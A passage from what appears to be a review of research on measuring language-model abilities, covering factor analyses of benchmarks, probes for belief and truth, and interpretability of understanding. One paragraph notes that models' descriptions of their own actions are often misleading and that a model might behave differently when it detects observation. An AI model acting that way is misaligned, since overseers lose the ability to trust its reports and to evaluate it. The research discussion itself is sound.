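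Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this analysis fitted the data less well than social scientists usually require. Burnell and colleagues had expected this with so few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied a related method to 77 models and interpreted the first three components as general, reasoning and programming capability. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment.

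Two studies from 2026 found only one factor in language models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (models at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks. Zhu kept only factors that explained more variation than would be likely in random data. The first factor explained as much variation as 9.53 single benchmarks, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second explained only as much as 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

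Factor analysis describes differences between models, so a single factor does not mean that models use one mechanism for everything. If translation and arithmetic depended on separate components in every model, but larger models were better at both, the two scores would rise together and the analysis would find one factor. A similar effect may explain part of Zhu's result, since newer models tend to be better at most things and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

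Zhu also found that the number of factors depends on what researchers want to do with them. The four benchmarks that tested economically useful work did not form a factor of their own. Yet when a benchmark was left out of the analysis, three factors predicted a model's score on it slightly better than the model's average score on the other benchmarks did. For the economic benchmarks, the three factors explained 80.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 77.1% for the average. The advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

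Factors can also group benchmarks in ways their names don't suggest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer shared a factor with TruthfulQA, and this factor had almost no correlation with strictness about refusing (0.01), even though Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should decline.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (September 2026) used much more data, covering 5,055 models and 858 individual questions from six benchmarks. It reports three factors, but its authors chose that number because the results were stable and easy to interpret. They named the factors quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The questions most strongly associated with each factor came largely from a single benchmark: GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively.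 Each benchmark may measure a distinct ability, or its questions may only share a format.

Researchers have less freedom to name factors after the fact if they specify the possible structures first. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out six competing structures and compares how well each explains the correlations between answers. A structure that explained them well would still be a theory of how models differ, and researchers would have to look inside a model to find out whether its components are divided the same way.

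### Is a benchmark better defined than a laboratory task?

A benchmark is better defined than most laboratory tasks in that it usually has a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, so researchers can give exactly the same test to hundreds of models. The name "Stroop", by contrast, covers many variations of a task. A benchmark score can still depend on the prompt and the model's settings, so Maimon and colleagues averaged each score over three prompts.

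It is much less clear which ability a benchmark measures. Zhu cites Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. A benchmark's format is a poor guide to the ability it measures. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers, but Maimon and colleagues found that they loaded on different factors, with GPQA associated with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with understanding long documents. A summarization task and a mathematics task shared a factor, perhaps because both require exact answers.

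These groupings are also open to interpretation, because Maimon and colleagues used language models to name the factors. So although benchmarks let researchers repeat a task exactly, they don't solve the operationalization problem that Francken and colleagues described for laboratory tasks.

### Belief, desire and intention

Other researchers have looked inside language models for the categories of common-sense psychology, which philosophers call folk psychology. They list the typical features of a mental state, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has the mental state if they find one. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this approach is fragile.

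Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for treating a language model's internal states as beliefs. The states should usually be accurate, be consistent with one another, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model does. Researchers often test the first condition by training a linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. If the probe succeeds, they may infer that the model has a "truth direction".

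Friedman and Duede give several reasons for caution about whether a probe has found a language model's representation of truth. One early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later work found directions that generalized better. But even a reliable probe might have found a different concept that fits the same examples, such as "widely believed by experts".

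Their main objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent. Beliefs should change with the evidence but not with the stakes, whereas what someone accepts can depend on the stakes. Acceptance can also meet all four conditions in a given setting, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes to tell the two apart.

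Intentions raise a similar problem. In experiments on rhyming couplets, a model seems to choose the final word of a line in advance, but an alternative word still influences what it writes. The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence that the model has no humanlike intention, since that would involve committing to one plan. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind, and that this can affect how they carry out the original one.

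They therefore recommend starting with the model's behaviour in many contexts, varying its training, instructions, prompts, tools and how much of the conversation it can see. They take inspiration from a 2017 neuroscience article by Krakauer and colleagues, which discusses fish that sense objects through an electric field. By watching the fish hunt, scientists learned that signals covering the whole body mostly came from other fish, while prey produced small local signals. The scientists then used local signals in experiments and found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

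This is a good argument against attributing a belief to a model on the basis of one successful probe. It is a weaker argument for putting behaviour first, because researchers can vary the context and measure internal states at the same time. Suppose researchers tell a model that a bridge is safe. They could change an inspection report in one set of prompts and the consequences of being wrong in another, then see which change affects the truth direction. If only the report affects it, the state is more like a belief than an acceptance. Friedman and Duede think that designing such a dataset would be a research project in itself, but their argument doesn't show that it would fail.

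Behavioural evidence also has weaknesses. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' descriptions of what they are doing are often misleading, and that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Internal measurements could help in both cases. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability can produce important results, but they don't expect it to contribute the most to our understanding of models.

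### Degrees of understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz are more optimistic about what internal findings can show. They argue that interpretability research supports attributing some understanding to language models, provided that researchers distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding: the model connects different appearances of the same thing, for example by using one feature for a bridge in descriptions of many kinds.
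- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects facts and keeps track of changes, as a network trained on moves in the board game Othello seems to keep track of the pieces.
- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on memorized cases and uses a compact circuit that connects them.

Each kind requires a particular internal organization, so researchers can look for one without deciding whether the model understands as people do. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models, unlike people, often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task.

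The arithmetic experiments described earlier show why it is useful to describe understanding in degrees. The "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs the same addition in sums and journal references, which suggests some principled understanding of addition. But many of the models that de Varda and colleagues tested could add numerals but failed when the same numbers were written as words. Such a model might have principled understanding of addition in one format and not in another, and a yes-or-no answer would hide this.

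Friedman and Duede's objection still applies in part, because a feature or circuit unifies different cases only if it works across them. Findings also depend heavily on the researcher's categories. In the Othello network, a probe for black and white pieces gives very different results from a probe for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. If researchers had tried only the first pair of categories, they might have underestimated what the network represents.

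Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar propose using cognitive science to organize the questions that interpretability researchers ask. They compare the field to psychology in the mid-twentieth century, when many psychologists moved from studying behaviour alone to studying mental representations and processes. In their scheme, semantic interpretation studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation studies what it does with those representations. For the "6 + 9" feature, researchers could ask the semantic question of which pairs of numbers activate it, and the algorithmic question of how later parts of the network use it to produce the final digit. They can ask both without assuming that the network has human memory, attention or judgment.

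### A guide or a claim?

A mental term such as "memory" can be a useful provisional guide even if it misdescribes what a language model does. Sun and colleagues point out that a person who reads a fact and later recalls it has to store it first, whereas a language model may still have the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can use at once. The term suggests a good experiment, removing the text to see whether the model can still answer. If it can't, the model was looking up the fact in its context, and calling this "memory retrieval" would wrongly suggest that it had stored the fact. Sun and colleagues therefore deny that the capabilities they describe are direct counterparts of human faculties, although names such as "judgment" make it easy to read them that way.

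To claim that a model contains a mental process, researchers need evidence that a component performs the operation that the process's name implies. NeuroCogMap has a group called "Binary Fact-Check", which was more active when Gemma 2 2B answered TruthfulQA questions truthfully. If the group checks facts, its activity should depend on whether a statement is true, even when the wording of the question and answer stays the same. If it responds equally to any answer containing "yes" or "no", researchers should replace the name, even though it was worth trying.
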